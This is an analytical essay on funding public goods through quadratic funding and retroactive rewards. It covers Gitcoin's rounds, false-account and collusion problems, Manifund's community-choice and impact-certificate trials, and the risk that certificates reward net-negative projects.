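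This argument doesn't help against false accounts, because one person has no reason to cheat themselves. It is also weaker when the same people take part in repeated rounds. Pasquini considers two project founders with $100 each who agree to split their money between both projects, with an unlimited matching pool. If both keep the agreement, each project receives $200 and each founder is $100 ahead. If one breaks it, that founder gains about $191 and the other loses $50. In a single round, each does better by cheating, but if rounds continue indefinitely, each can punish the other by withdrawing support next time.

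When larger groups of founders agree to back one another, the deal can be profitable even if some of them break it. Pasquini calculates that a deal among 25 founders is profitable as long as more than 20% of them keep to it, or about 60% if the pool can pay only a twentieth of the match. A limited pool therefore makes such deals less attractive but doesn't prevent them.

To an outsider, donors who make such a deal may look just like colleagues who admire each other's work. Buterin and colleagues call it a paradox that the rule is meant to help communities form but works properly only if donors don't already have strong ties outside it.

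### Identity checks

The most obvious defence is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Buterin and colleagues consider this essential. They also want sponsors to audit small groups that draw large matches and to fine cheats much more than they stole. According to dwddao and colleagues, Gitcoin's checks work mainly by making each account costly to fake.

Each of the 100 false accounts above earned about $25, so that attack would lose money if each account cost more than $25 to fake. But the attacker could instead use ten accounts that each give $1,000. These would take $4,581 from the pool, or $458 per account, and the attacker would still get the donations back. To deter this version, each account would have to cost more than $458 to fake.

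*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines the same weakness in quadratic voting, where a person's votes grow with the square root of the money behind them. On Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on its rules, an attacker who split money among many wallets needed an average of $74,900 to match the honest voters. In a single wallet, that sum bought less than 0.4% of the votes required. Charging for each wallet makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it, because the attacker can keep buying votes at a constant price. By the paper's formula, quadrupling the charge only halves the votes each dollar buys. In quadratic funding the attacker gets the donations back, so a charge per account should be a stronger deterrent than it is in voting, but it still has to rise with the size of the pool.

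Identity checks can also deter honest donors. Someone who has to prove their identity before giving $1 may decide not to bother, and some people would rather give anonymously. Losing many small donors would be especially damaging to quadratic funding, which is designed to reflect their preferences.

### Limits on each pair

Buterin's proposal in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* accepts that some donors will coordinate and limits what any two of them can draw together. Under the ordinary rule, a pair adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts. Buterin multiplies that amount by

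*M*/(*M* + *T*),

where *M* is a sum chosen by the sponsor and *T* measures how much the two have in common. To find *T*, take the square root of the product of their gifts to each project they both support, and add these up over all such projects. The more two people fund the same things, the less the sponsor adds. No pair can draw more than 2*M*, so *k* colluders can never take more than *k*(*k* − 1)*M*.

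The table shows the matches with *M* set at $10, before the sponsor scales them to fit the pool.

| | Ordinary rule | With a limit on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| P: 100 donors of $1 | $9,900 | $9,000 |
| Q: 4 donors of $25 | $300 | $86 |
| 100 false accounts of $1 | $9,900 | $9,000 |
| 2 colluders with $100,000 each | $200,000 | $20 |

The limit ruins the two wealthy colluders' scheme, but it hardly affects someone with 100 small false accounts, so the sponsor still needs to check identities. It also sharply reduces the match for Q, whose four donors gave substantial sums to something they all needed. Buterin suggests lowering *M* until the matches fit the pool. With only P and Q in the round, *M* would be about $1.06, and Q's match would be $12 instead of $150.

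A commenter on the proposal worried that the limit would disadvantage people who care deeply about climate change and all support the same projects. Buterin agreed that it is harder on people with strong preferences, but said that close-knit groups need less help because they already have other ways to cooperate. That is a good answer for a family or a town, but less convincing for people around the world who have never met and happen to want the same thing.

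Another commenter pointed out that two conspirators could avoid the limit by never donating to the same project. Each could run a separate campaign to persuade innocent people to support a fake project. Buterin doubted that any rule could prevent this, because donations from people who benefit look the same as donations from people who have been fooled.

### Matching by cluster

Connection-oriented cluster matching, which Miller and colleagues designed for Gitcoin, gives more weight to agreement between donors who otherwise support different things. Gitcoin introduced it in late 2023, and most of its rounds from then until the 2025 paper used the method alone or blended with the ordinary rule.

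The algorithm first sorts donors into groups. Gitcoin makes one group per project, containing everyone who donated to it. A donor's weight in a group is the share of their giving that went to that project. To calculate the match for project P, the algorithm takes each pair of groups, R and S, and adds up the weighted gifts to P from people in R but not S. It does the same for people in S but not R, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. It then adds the results for all pairs and scales the total to fit the pool.

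Suppose each of P's 100 donors also gives $1 to one other project, and 50 choose R while 50 choose S. Half of each donor's weight is in R or S, so the R and S groups each supply $25 of weighted gifts to P, and the square root of 25 × 25 is 25. The algorithm counts each pair of groups twice, which gives P a match of $50 before scaling. If all 100 had chosen R, P would get no match, because it would have no donors from the S group.

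Gitcoin's published algorithm stops simple Sybil attacks, in which one person donates from many accounts. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes a project called Crypto Babes Club with 207 donors. Their accounts were all created around the same time, and they had given similar amounts to that project and nothing to any other. The algorithm gives no match to a project supported only by such donors.

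A more careful attacker can still profit by copying P's donors exactly. Suppose the attacker's 100 accounts each give $1 to a fake project, and 50 of them also give $1 to R while the other 50 give $1 to S. P, R, S and the fake project would then each get a quarter of the pool, or $1,275. The attacker loses only the $100 that went to R and S. Smaller gifts to R and S would cost less, but they would also shrink the accounts' weights in those groups and so reduce the match. Gitcoin abandoned an earlier way of grouping donors that lacked this safeguard, because colluders could look unconnected by scattering tiny gifts.

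The first version of the algorithm failed for a different reason. Miller and colleagues had proved that its matches would grow more slowly than a group's donations, however closely the group coordinated. The algorithm ensured this by taking an extra square root whenever it found a connection between a donor and the other group. Nearly everyone at Gitcoin had some connection, so it reduced almost every gift and gave projects nearly equal matches. Users could not see how good projects were supposed to stand out. The replacement does not guarantee that matches grow more slowly than donations, but its results were more useful.

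Miller and colleagues tested cluster matching by simulating 25 donors in five groups deciding how much to give to one project. It produced at least as much total benefit as the ordinary rule at every level of concern for others that they tried, even when the groups poorly reflected who cared about whom. The simulation had an unlimited pool and no competing projects, so it is weak evidence about a real round. One of the three researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin during some of the project.

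Cluster matching can penalise donors who agree independently. One of the eight volunteers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed about running Gitcoin rounds complained that it gives such donors too little weight. Q would get no match if its four teams supported nothing else. New projects have a similar problem when their first supporters come from outside the existing community. Gitcoin advises against using the algorithm in tight-knit groups, and suggests blending it with the ordinary rule to soften the effect.

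Cluster matching also makes it harder for donors to predict what a gift will do. Under the ordinary rule, any gift to a project with other donors attracts some matching money. Under cluster matching it may attract none, and four of the eight interviewees worried that people would have less reason to take part.

### Private voting

Cluster matching and limits on pairs rely on detecting suspicious patterns in the donations. Private voting is meant to prevent bribery, one kind of collusion, by making it impossible for donors to prove how they donated.

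Suppose Q's organiser gives a stranger $75 and asks them to donate $25 of it to Q and keep the rest. Q now has five donors of $25, so its full match rises from $300 to $500, and its share of the $5,100 pool rises from $150 to $245. Q also gets the $25 back as a donation, so the organiser is $45 better off.

If donations are public, the organiser can check that the stranger kept the bargain. In a private system, donors deposit their money and send encrypted instructions for dividing it, which they can secretly replace before the round closes. The stranger can show the organiser an instruction to fund Q and then send another that moves the $25 elsewhere. An organiser who knows this has little reason to pay. MACI is the best-known system of this type, but dwddao and colleagues report that it is hard to use, which has so far limited it to medium-sized votes.

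Secrecy works less well for small projects. With only five donors, the organiser could tell from Q's published total that $25 was missing. Secrecy also does nothing to stop false accounts, since an attacker doesn't need proof of their own donations, and it can make those accounts harder to catch. The 207 accounts in Gitcoin's example were easy to spot because anyone could see that they had all given to the same project and nothing else. With encrypted instructions, outsiders would have to trust whoever holds the key to look for such patterns.

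## What happened when quadratic funding was tried?

Gitcoin has run the longest trial of quadratic funding, mostly to support free software for Ethereum. Foundations, companies and nonprofits supply its matching pools. Researchers can use its records to measure how often the problems in the theory occurred in practice, but it is much harder to tell whether the money went to the best projects.

### Gitcoin since 2019

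Gitcoin's first round, in 2019, raised $38,000 from 200 donors. Gitcoin reports distributing $0.7 million that year, $2.8 million in 2020, $13.2 million in 2021 and $21.4 million in 2022, a total of about $38 million. Cervone's *A longitudinal assessment of Gitcoin Grants impact on open source developer activity* gives the same total, with $22 million from sponsors and $16 million from donors, spread over more than 3,000 projects. Gitcoin has also published a total of $50.8 million for its first 15 rounds, which probably includes bounties and other payments that Cervone counts separately.

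The rounds have since shrunk. Round 15, in September 2022, distributed $4.4 million. Gitcoin reports about $2.2 million for round 20 and $933,000 for round 21, in August 2024.

Gitcoin also changed how it divides the money. In round four it split the pool into $125,000 for technology and $75,000 for media, according to a review on HackerNoon. Donors chose the winners within each category, but Gitcoin and its sponsors decided how much each category got. Later it gave more weight to donors who proved their identity, and most rounds now cap the share of the pool that one project can take. Cluster matching was introduced in late 2023 and became the usual method. Miller and colleagues count 38 rounds since then, of which 32 used it, alone or in a blend. Those 32 gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million in matching.

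Quadratic funding is now only one of Gitcoin's methods. According to a Gitcoin budget proposal, the organisation dissolved its business unit, Grants Lab, in mid-2025, and co-founder Kevin Owocki returned to lead it. Gitcoin's *GG24 is LIVE* describes the 24th round, held later that year, as the first "to move beyond QF". In 2026, Gitcoin plans to build on that round by organising funding by field and using several methods.

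### Small gifts and small pools

Most donors gave very little. Pasquini studied the 8,450 gifts that 1,234 donors made to 249 projects in round seven, which began in September 2020. The median gift was under $5, and 80% of gifts were under $10. The median donor made three gifts, but a fifth of donors supported more than ten projects.

There were so many small gifts that the full matches in the main categories exceeded the pools in less than four days, in a round that lasted more than two weeks. Round eight had four times as many donors and smaller pools, and by the end the pool for community projects covered less than 1% of the full match.

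Pasquini's estimates support his argument that small pools also divide the money badly. He used the donations to estimate how much another dollar for each project would be worth to all its donors combined. Under the best division, this value would be the same for every project. In round seven's smallest category, where the pool covered about half the full match, it was close to $1.90 for nearly all 19 projects. In round eight's community category, the average was $25 and the standard deviation was $21, so an extra dollar was worth far more for some projects than for others. The estimates rely on people donating according to their own benefit, which many of them probably didn't.

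Donors gave less as the matching rate fell. Pasquini's model implies that a donor who would give $8 with a full match would give about $5 when the pool covered only a twentieth of that match. But donors did not give more when sponsors unexpectedly raised the three main pools by 25% midway through round seven. Pasquini attributes this to the full matches growing so fast that the increase barely changed the matching rate.

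### False accounts

The table, based on Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*, shows how many donors Gitcoin excluded from matching because it believed their accounts were fake.

| Round | Donors | Share of donors excluded | Share of donated money excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 5% | not given |
| 12 | 27,260 | 30% | 22% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 12% | 5% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 36% | 19% |
| 15 | 39,758 | 23% | 17% |

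Gitcoin combined three ways of finding false accounts. In round 12, people checked 4,997 accounts and judged 31% of them false, according to *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021). Fixed rules flagged another 2,543, and a machine-learning model flagged 3,986 of the remaining 21,179.

These numbers are uncertain. Bernardineli estimated that 26% of accounts in round 12 were false on one way of counting and 16% on another. He also estimated that false accounts gave 12% of the donated money, against 22% in Gitcoin's table. In the following round, the process flagged only 84% as many accounts as human reviewers would have, according to *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13* (Bernardineli, 2022). But the reviewers were guessing too, since nobody knew for certain which accounts were false.

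Many suspicious accounts were probably not meant to steer the match. A commenter on Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* suggested that some belonged to people hoping to qualify for an airdrop, in which a new project gives free tokens to active users. These accounts still distort the match. The commenter also acknowledged that some belonged to new users and that the algorithm was fairly aggressive in round 14. One project leader wrote on Gitcoin's forum that he was certain it had excluded genuine donors to his climate project.

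Identity checks were not enough on their own. In round 15, 58% of the excluded donors held a Gitcoin Passport, a collection of credentials meant to show that an account belongs to a real person, according to Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis*. The Passport may still have been useful, but judging that would require knowing what share of honest donors held one.

Cheating could let a few projects take small amounts of matching money from many others. In round 15, Gitcoin found a ring of 33 projects that was due to receive about $250,000 in matching. When it excluded the suspicious donors, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000 each.

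Sponsors adopt quadratic funding partly to avoid judging projects themselves, but Gitcoin ended up judging both projects and donors. According to the GR14 brief, it paid 25 people $26,350 to check 6,000 accounts in round 12. In round 15, a main reviewer and two assistants reviewed about 1,150 applications and approved 700, and the team also handled some 70 disputes. Donors determined how the money was divided only among the projects that staff had approved.

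### Founders who fund each other

Real people can also cooperate to draw more matching money. To look for this, Pasquini compared each project's registered team members with the list of donors. When a team's members gave to other projects, members of about 20% of those teams gave back. He calls this figure a lower bound, because Gitcoin's records may miss some team members, but later treats it as a ceiling on how much of the giving such deals could explain. Both can be true, because the records can miss some exchanges and also include innocent ones. People who work in the same field often like each other's projects.

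One of his tests helps to separate deliberate trading from friendship. Founders who trade gifts gain more when their projects are in different categories, because the projects then don't compete for the same matching pool. Deliberate traders should therefore have favoured partners in other categories. Community projects did so slightly, with 71% of their exchanges crossing categories against the 67% expected by chance. For infrastructure projects the share was about what chance predicts, and for application projects it was lower, at 56% against an expected 67%. This looks more like friendship than a scheme, though gifts between friends also distort the matching.

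### What the crowd rewarded

Six of the eight volunteer round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that the ordinary rule favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest. They argued, plausibly, that donors have no time to read hundreds of descriptions and so pick the projects they know. A team can therefore gain more from advertising than from improving its software, and one manager thought some winners were better at marketing than at building. Another manager thought that a heavily promoted project may win once or twice, but that donors leave if it doesn't deliver.

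All eight interviewees preferred cluster matching as a way of dividing money, and five said that it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit the community. Four worried that it would discourage participation, but two others thought it would encourage donors to look at more projects, because a gift attracts more matching money when the donor also supports other projects. Cluster matching's designers conducted the interviews, though they asked open questions and did not interview Gitcoin employees.

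Neither Pasquini nor Miller and colleagues scored the projects on what they later achieved, so it is unclear from their work how often a popular project was also a good one. In the interviews, people who had run the rounds and watched projects come back for more money doubted that popularity was a reliable sign of quality.

### Manifund's community-choice round

In August 2024 Manifund tried quadratic funding on projects that serve the effective altruism community, including some in AI safety. Manifund (2024) argued that a few large funders made most of the decisions and that local knowledge was getting lost. An anonymous donor supplied $200,000, half for participants to give away and half for the matching pool.

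Everyone could claim $100, plus another $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, such as organising a local group, working at an effective altruism organisation or pledging to give away 10% of their income. These claims used up the $100,000 within hours, according to a participant who came too late. Manifund suggested that people reward projects that had already benefited them, and let them fund their own projects. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants and 79 grants.

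In theory, a small gift carries information because the donor could have kept the money. In this round, donors were given the money to donate, so it worked more like a vote, and the matching rule encourages donors in that position to follow the crowd. Suppose you have $100 and think that another dollar would do equal good at projects A and B. A already has 20 donors of $100 and B has ten. An extra dollar draws the same match at both projects when you have given $80 to A and $20 to B. Before scaling, this split moves about 5% more money than giving $50 to each. That is a mild reason to favour A, but it would widen A's lead if enough people acted on it.

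Most participants probably didn't work this out. In the comments, one person advised donors to give in proportion to how good they thought each project was, which would mean $50 each, and another gave an example where that advice fails. In reply to an earlier question, Austin Chen of Manifund said that quadratic funding has problems with collusion and especially usability. He had chosen it mainly to rally people interested in unusual funding methods. He wasn't very worried about cheating because the sums were small, donors couldn't withdraw the money and everyone could see the donations.

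Manifund's matching account, *EA Community Choice*, paid the career advisers 80,000 Hours $2,566, about twice what an equal split among 79 projects would have given them. Its other payments included $735 for a forecasting tool, $197 for an introductory biosecurity course, $107 for a new group in Latvia, $96 for a project to test messages about AI risk, and $29 for one to democratise charity evaluation.

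Supporting 80,000 Hours was defensible, since an evaluator at Lightcone Commons listed its video team for $1.16 million two years later. But $2,566 makes almost no difference to an organisation of that size, while it might have paid for the whole biosecurity course. Asking people what had helped them was bound to favour organisations that had already reached many people. A donor interested in marginal value would instead have asked who most needed another $2,000.

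Manifund does not appear to have published its own assessment of the round. Before it began, Chen said strong participation would make him more interested in repeating it. Some participants were enthusiastic. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a couple describe spending several evenings discussing how to give away $600, and conclude that the community has much untapped wisdom. They also published notes on most of the projects, which may have been more useful to later funders than the $600 was to the recipients.

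### A round for Ethereum security

The closest comparison for defensive tools is a round for projects that protect Ethereum and its users, such as monitoring systems and safer wallets. It came from TheDAO Security Fund, which uses unclaimed money from an investment fund that a hacker drained in 2016. According to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), the fund expects to earn about $8 million a year from these assets and distribute it through quadratic funding, retroactive grants and ranked-choice voting.

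Its first round ran on Giveth, another donation platform, from April 23 to May 14, 2026. The matching pool opened with 500 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth just over $1 million, according to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund's First Funding Round Goes Live with Over $1M* (2026). By the time of the results it had grown to 637 ETH, or about $1.3 million at the same price. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) calls the round one of the largest security-focused quadratic rounds on Ethereum.

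The organisers gave verified security experts additional weight alongside the crowd (Giveth, 2026). This was a sensible precaution, because many security contributors work in the background and ordinary users rarely know who prevented an attack (EtherWorld). But someone then has to choose the experts, and quadratic funding was supposed to make that choice less important. The projects have had only a few months to use the money, so it is too early to judge how well the experts and the crowd chose together.

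### The case for the crowd

Defenders of quadratic funding can point to how many donors it attracted and how much they gave. Even if every donor Gitcoin excluded in round 15 was fake, more than 30,000 remained, about 150 times as many as in the first round. Cervone calculates that the community gave about 75 cents for each dollar from sponsors. In round six, donors gave $227,847, more than the sponsors' $175,000, according to Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*.

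A newcomer would probably attract less. Ma Earth, which supports projects that restore land, put up about $100,000 for its first round on Gitcoin. The round drew $20,000 from about 400 donors and another $40,000 from one anonymous donor. Gitcoin's donors may also have hoped for free tokens, which a sponsor in AI safety could not offer.

Having many donors can help a project beyond the money they give. Gitcoin's *Signal as Important as Capital* cites Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group that raised more than $1 million from over 11,000 contributors between 2020 and 2023 and could show policymakers that it had wide support. A program officer's grant can't show this. But the number of donors is a reliable sign of support only if the donors are checked well, and Gitcoin excluded more than a fifth of donors in three of the five rounds in the table.

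Manifund's round gives some support to the claim that crowds find small projects that staff miss. One participant found several African animal welfare organisations they hadn't known about. Another doubted that other community funders were well placed to consider requests for a few hundred dollars, which they argued can go a long way where volunteers already do most of the work. That participant also admitted to giving partly as encouragement. Program officers have little reason to investigate a $500 request, so a crowd may well be the only funder that considers it.

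But much of this benefit came from listing the projects publicly and giving people money to direct. Manifund could have done both without the matching formula, which gave $29 to one project and $2,566 to one of the best-known organisations in the movement.

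## How do retroactive rewards work, and who pays until they arrive?

Retroactive funders don't have to predict which projects will succeed, but researchers still need salaries in the meantime. Either they work unpaid until the reward arrives, or someone else pays them in the hope of collecting it later.

### Buying good deeds

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers concerned about AI risk, tried retroactive rewards in 2015. Their announcement, *$10k of experimental EA funding*, invited people to sell "certificates of impact" in good work they had already done. Sellers named the lowest price they would accept, and a "truthful auction" set the awards (Christiano and Grace, 2015, *2015 impact purchase*). In such an auction, sellers gain nothing by naming a false price.

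The Impact Purchase's first round drew eight submissions, including research, translation, mentoring and party planning, according to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). Ben Kuhn sold half of the credit for a review of research on donation matching. In *Explaining impact purchases*, he told readers to consider the review only half as much of a good deed as before. Otherwise, he and the buyer could both claim full credit for the review and count the same good twice.

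Christiano and Grace thought, based on the price, that about $1,200 would buy an investigation as good as Kuhn's. They stressed that their valuations were rough, because a fund this small couldn't justify long evaluations. In *Rounds 1 – 5*, Christiano and Grace (2015) based some prices on how much a project had led other people to donate. They also reported trouble with bias, dividing credit for joint work and getting people to apply.

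Buying finished work did not settle who would pay to start it. *Projections vs. Evaluations*, also by Christiano and Grace, accepts that many projects need a large funder to predict their value at the start. It suggests that small successes could grow gradually, or that founders and interested philanthropists could pay first. But early backers would get no return for choosing well.

### The results oracle

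Optimism gave the idea a much larger budget. In July 2021 its blog published an essay by Jinglan Wang and others, written with Vitalik Buterin. The essay's main argument is that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful, as Matuschak explains in *Retroactive public goods funding*. The essay also argues that investors back startups because they can sell their shares if the startup succeeds, whereas nobody buys a successful public good. A funder that reliably paid for successful public goods would give investors a reason to back them.

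The essay calls this funder a "results oracle". In its simplest form, a group of experts picks the most valuable projects and divides a fixed sum among them. In a more elaborate version, each project's contributors receive project tokens, which the oracle promises to buy at a minimum price.

Suppose a team holds 100,000 tokens and the oracle offers $2 for each, so the project has earned $200,000. A trader who thinks there is an even chance that the oracle will later raise its offer to $5 would pay up to $3.50 for a token. The market price is therefore a forecast of the oracle's judgment. According to an encyclopedia entry by Leo (2023), tokens also let other funders reward the same project, or let the oracle reward it again.

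Teams that need money immediately could sell tokens before doing the work. A later text excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Optimism* describes this as part of the plan from the beginning. The buyers would carry the risk of failure, and the oracle would pay them if the project succeeded.

### Why a funder might pay an investor

An impact certificate does the same job without a blockchain. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a founder who needs $1 million to fight malaria and sells investors shares in the project's impact. Their pledges are binding only if the project raises the full amount. If the project succeeds, a charitable foundation buys the shares for what the success was worth, perhaps $5 million. If it fails, the investors lose their money and the foundation pays nothing.

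Alexander explains why a foundation might pay more for a successful project than it cost. Suppose one in four malaria projects works, each project costs $1 million, and a success is worth $5 million. A foundation that can't predict which projects will work spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million per success. If the foundation buys successes from the investor at any price between $2 million and $4 million, both are better off.

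If everyone can see that a project is good, the investor contributes no judgment and the foundation pays more. Alexander mentions an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure salary for work that big foundations might value at $10 million a year. Paying full value for that work would cost more than ten times as much and produce no more research. The extra money would go to the researcher or to whoever bought the shares first.

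### The reward an investor needs

Suppose a project costs *C*, and an investor could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere. The investor thinks the project has a probability *p* of succeeding, and that the funder has a probability *q* of recognising a success and paying for it. If payment takes *t* years, the investor breaks even with a reward of

*C* × (1 + *r*)*ᵗ* / (*p* × *q*).

The table applies this to work that costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of success.

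| What the investor allows for | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| The 10% chance of success | $1 million |
| Also a three-year wait, at 15% a year | $1.52 million |
| Also even odds that the funder recognises the success | $3.04 million |

Few investors would accept these figures, because each project is so unlikely to pay anything. In the last row, the chance is 5%, so someone who put $2 million into 20 such projects would have a 36% chance of getting nothing back.

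The funder may pay less than the last row shows. If it really does overlook half of the successes, it pays nothing for those, so its average is $1.52 million per success. If it would have rewarded every success and investors merely doubted it, it pays the full $3.04 million for each. A funder known for rewarding every success could offer half as much.

Grants paid in advance would buy one success for $1 million on average. To match that at $1.52 million, investors would have to choose projects that succeed 15.2% of the time instead of 10%. If the funder earns 5% a year on its money during the three years, the required rate falls to about 13%. The funder also saves staff time. Denis Drescher, whose team was building a marketplace for certificates, points out that a funder expecting one project in ten to succeed would have a tenth as much evaluating to do. When program officers are scarce,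 that saving could be worth more than the interest.

Retroactive funding therefore depends heavily on whether investors trust the funder. A foundation with a new director or a new interest may stop buying the kind of work it used to reward. Alexander suggests that funders publish what they would have paid for past projects, or announce rough prices. For example, a funder could offer $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment comparable to a named earlier one, and $100,000 for a minor one. Rough prices can cover unexpected results, but they still discourage work unlike anything on the list.

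Investors also have to guess how much other investors will put in. If a funder sets aside $1 million for rewards and investors put $10 million into projects, the investors get back 10 cents per dollar on average, however good the projects are.

Without investors, the people doing the work must cover their own costs until the reward arrives. Owocki (2026) notes in *Retroactive Funding* that established teams can manage this but independent contributors often can't. Filecoin, a data-storage network that copied Optimism's method, gave 92% of the money in its second round to returning applicants. Owocki, an advocate of retroactive funding, attributes this mainly to judges rewarding names they know. Having to work unpaid for months probably kept some newcomers away too.

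### Paying for lucky gambles

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argue that certificates are dangerous because their value can never fall below zero. A project with even odds of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm does $1 million of harm on average. But if a funder pays $1 million for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the project's backers receive $500,000 on average. Anyone who can run the project for less than that has a financial reason to do so.

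An ordinary grant can also fund a harmful project, but at least one donor must believe the project is good. With certificates, everyone involved can expect the project to do harm and still make money. Short selling doesn't correct the price either. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well and earning its certificate holders $1 million, the certificates are worth $100,000, and anyone who sells them short for less will lose money on average.

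Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about projects on catastrophic risks, which might publicise dangerous information, run hazardous experiments or intensify the race between AI companies. A designer of certificate markets, commenting on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, expects current designs to make the alignment problem worse. Progress in AI consists largely of shared knowledge and software, which a market for public goods rewards.

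Drescher's team replied that prizes already have this flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a following can already reward reckless work, and few investors will bet heavily on a project outside the stated interests of the main funders. The comparison with prizes is reassuring about small essay contests, but less so about a market with billions of dollars in it, which is the case that worried Ofer. He pointed out that no large retroactive fund for catastrophic risks existed, so a successful market would create a temptation that most people in the field did not yet face.

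The objection also applies to the people who build these markets. If they could sell certificates for their own work, they would profit if the market turned out well but lose little if it did harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want donors to fund this work only in advance.

### Three repairs

One proposal is to pay no more than a project seemed worth beforehand, even if it turned out better. The gamble above was worth less than nothing beforehand, so its backers would get nothing. But a strict limit also rules out good gambles. Research that costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good is worth $1 million beforehand, ten times its cost. Investors would still refuse to fund it, because they need $1.52 million if it succeeds to cover their failures and the three-year wait, and the reward would be at most $1 million.

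A looser rule would reject only projects that looked harmful beforehand and pay the rest in full. This would rescue the good research but make some risky projects too attractive. A project with even odds of doing $1 million of good or $900,000 of harm is worth $50,000 on average. Its backers would expect an average reward of $500,000, so they could spend $400,000 on it and still expect to profit.

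Both versions work only if every buyer follows the rule. If nine careful funders refuse to buy a certificate, its price depends on the chance that a careless tenth funder will buy it. In the first example, if investors see a 30% chance of finding such a buyer, the harmful project is still worth $150,000 to them. Careful buyers can also make mistakes, because a project that ended well looks safer in hindsight than it was.

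A second fix is to keep risky fields out of the market. Drescher's team ran its marketplace as an ordinary website that it could shut down, and was willing to approve each certificate before publishing it. The team preferred finished papers and articles, which have identifiable authors and don't change into something else later. These precautions should work for many kinds of projects, but an AI safety paper can itself be dangerous. Whoever approves the certificates has to judge in advance which work is dangerous, which is part of a program officer's job. Alexander thinks spotting possible harm may be easier than predicting success, which seems right for projects such as experiments with dangerous viruses. It is harder to tell whether a new training method will help safety more than it speeds up AI.

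The third repair makes backers liable for harm. A commenter on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post proposed that backers put down a deposit, which the funder could destroy if the project did harm. A $1 million deposit would remove the expected profit from the gamble, but it would be expensive for honest backers too. At 15% a year, locking up $1 million for three years costs about $520,000 in lost returns, more than the $500,000 that backers of a harmless project with the same odds of success could expect. Safer projects could have smaller deposits, but only if somebody judged the risks beforehand.

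With insurance, insurers would do that job with their own money at stake. An insurer would charge about $1.5 million to cover the $3 million of possible harm, and much less for a safe project. A trusted board would estimate any harm afterward. dwddao and colleagues suggest a similar tool called allocation bonds, in which early funders stake money on their choices and lose it if those choices prove ineffective.

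Liability works only up to the amount that the insurer or backer can pay. No insurer could cover a catastrophe, and it may never be possible to trace a slight acceleration of dangerous AI to the paper that caused it. Traders might also prefer a rival market that requires no deposits, although charities could refuse to buy there. Of the three fixes, excluding risky fields looks the most practical, at least while one organisation controls the market and the buyers are a few known funders.

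### The trials so far

Manifund and Astral Codex Ten have run most of the effective altruism community's trials of impact certificates. The table uses figures from Astral Codex Ten and from Manifund's reviews of its own work.

| Trial | Final buyer | Money from investors | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting projects, 2023 | Astral Codex Ten and Manifold | $33,220 for 18 projects | $31,125 |
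| Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, 2023 | The contest, through its prizes | Not given, for 5 essays | No prizes for the 5 essays |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Manifold | Not given | $16,000 to 12 projects |
| Astral Codex Ten grants, 2024 | Five charitable funders | About $50,000 for 12 projects | Not published |

The first trial is the best documented. Astral Codex Ten and Manifold, the prediction-market site from which Manifund grew, promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Five judges valued the results after six months, and the median valuation set each project's price, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. At those prices, only one project made money, a course on rational thinking at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought all its certificates for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Astral Codex Ten and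 Manifold then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, which brought the total from $21,125 to $31,125.

Three of the 18 projects were profitable. If investors had put equal sums into all 18, those three would have needed to return an average of six times their cost for investors to break even. The Maryland course returned 25 times its cost, but the other two returned less than twice theirs. Founders who had kept shares received part of the $31,125, including about $4,300 for two of them, so investors as a group lost at least 19%.

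Alexander was more disappointed by the investors' choices than by their losses. They gave the most money, $8,000, to a plan to subsidise prediction markets, but the judges saw little need for the plan. The investors ignored the *Base Rate Times*, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. With an ordinary grant, a funder could have paid his costs.

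The judges also found it harder to value past work than the theory suggests. One project was building a market for certificates in Indian investigative journalism. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median was $1,000. The work was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future, and Alexander offered the holders the option of waiting for a later valuation of up to $10,000. He calculated that the Maryland course might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to give heavily or do important work, but most judges valued it at $5,000 to $10,000.

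Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and a Manifund organiser quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post gave it 6. Alexander admitted that the market was artificial because it had a single buyer with a small budget and a fixed date of sale.

The 2024 round was meant to be more realistic. It had five possible buyers. Three belonged to EA Funds, a group of effective altruist grantmaking funds, and the others were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Astral Codex Ten's next round of grants. According to Manifund (2024), they agreed to consider paying what they would have paid in advance for a project certain to succeed. Investors backed 12 projects, including the first year of AI Safety Tokyo (Manifold, *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*).

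Investors had weaker projects to choose from in 2024 because Astral Codex Ten had already given $1.35 million in ordinary grants to the 33 projects it liked best. About a third of the $50,000 came from a single donor, who gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and gave one of them another $5,000. For legal reasons, investors had to donate any profit to charity (Manifund). This let Manifund accept people who weren't wealthy enough to buy unregistered securities, but it also removed much of the incentive the design relies on. Some volunteers disliked being asked to seek a profit.

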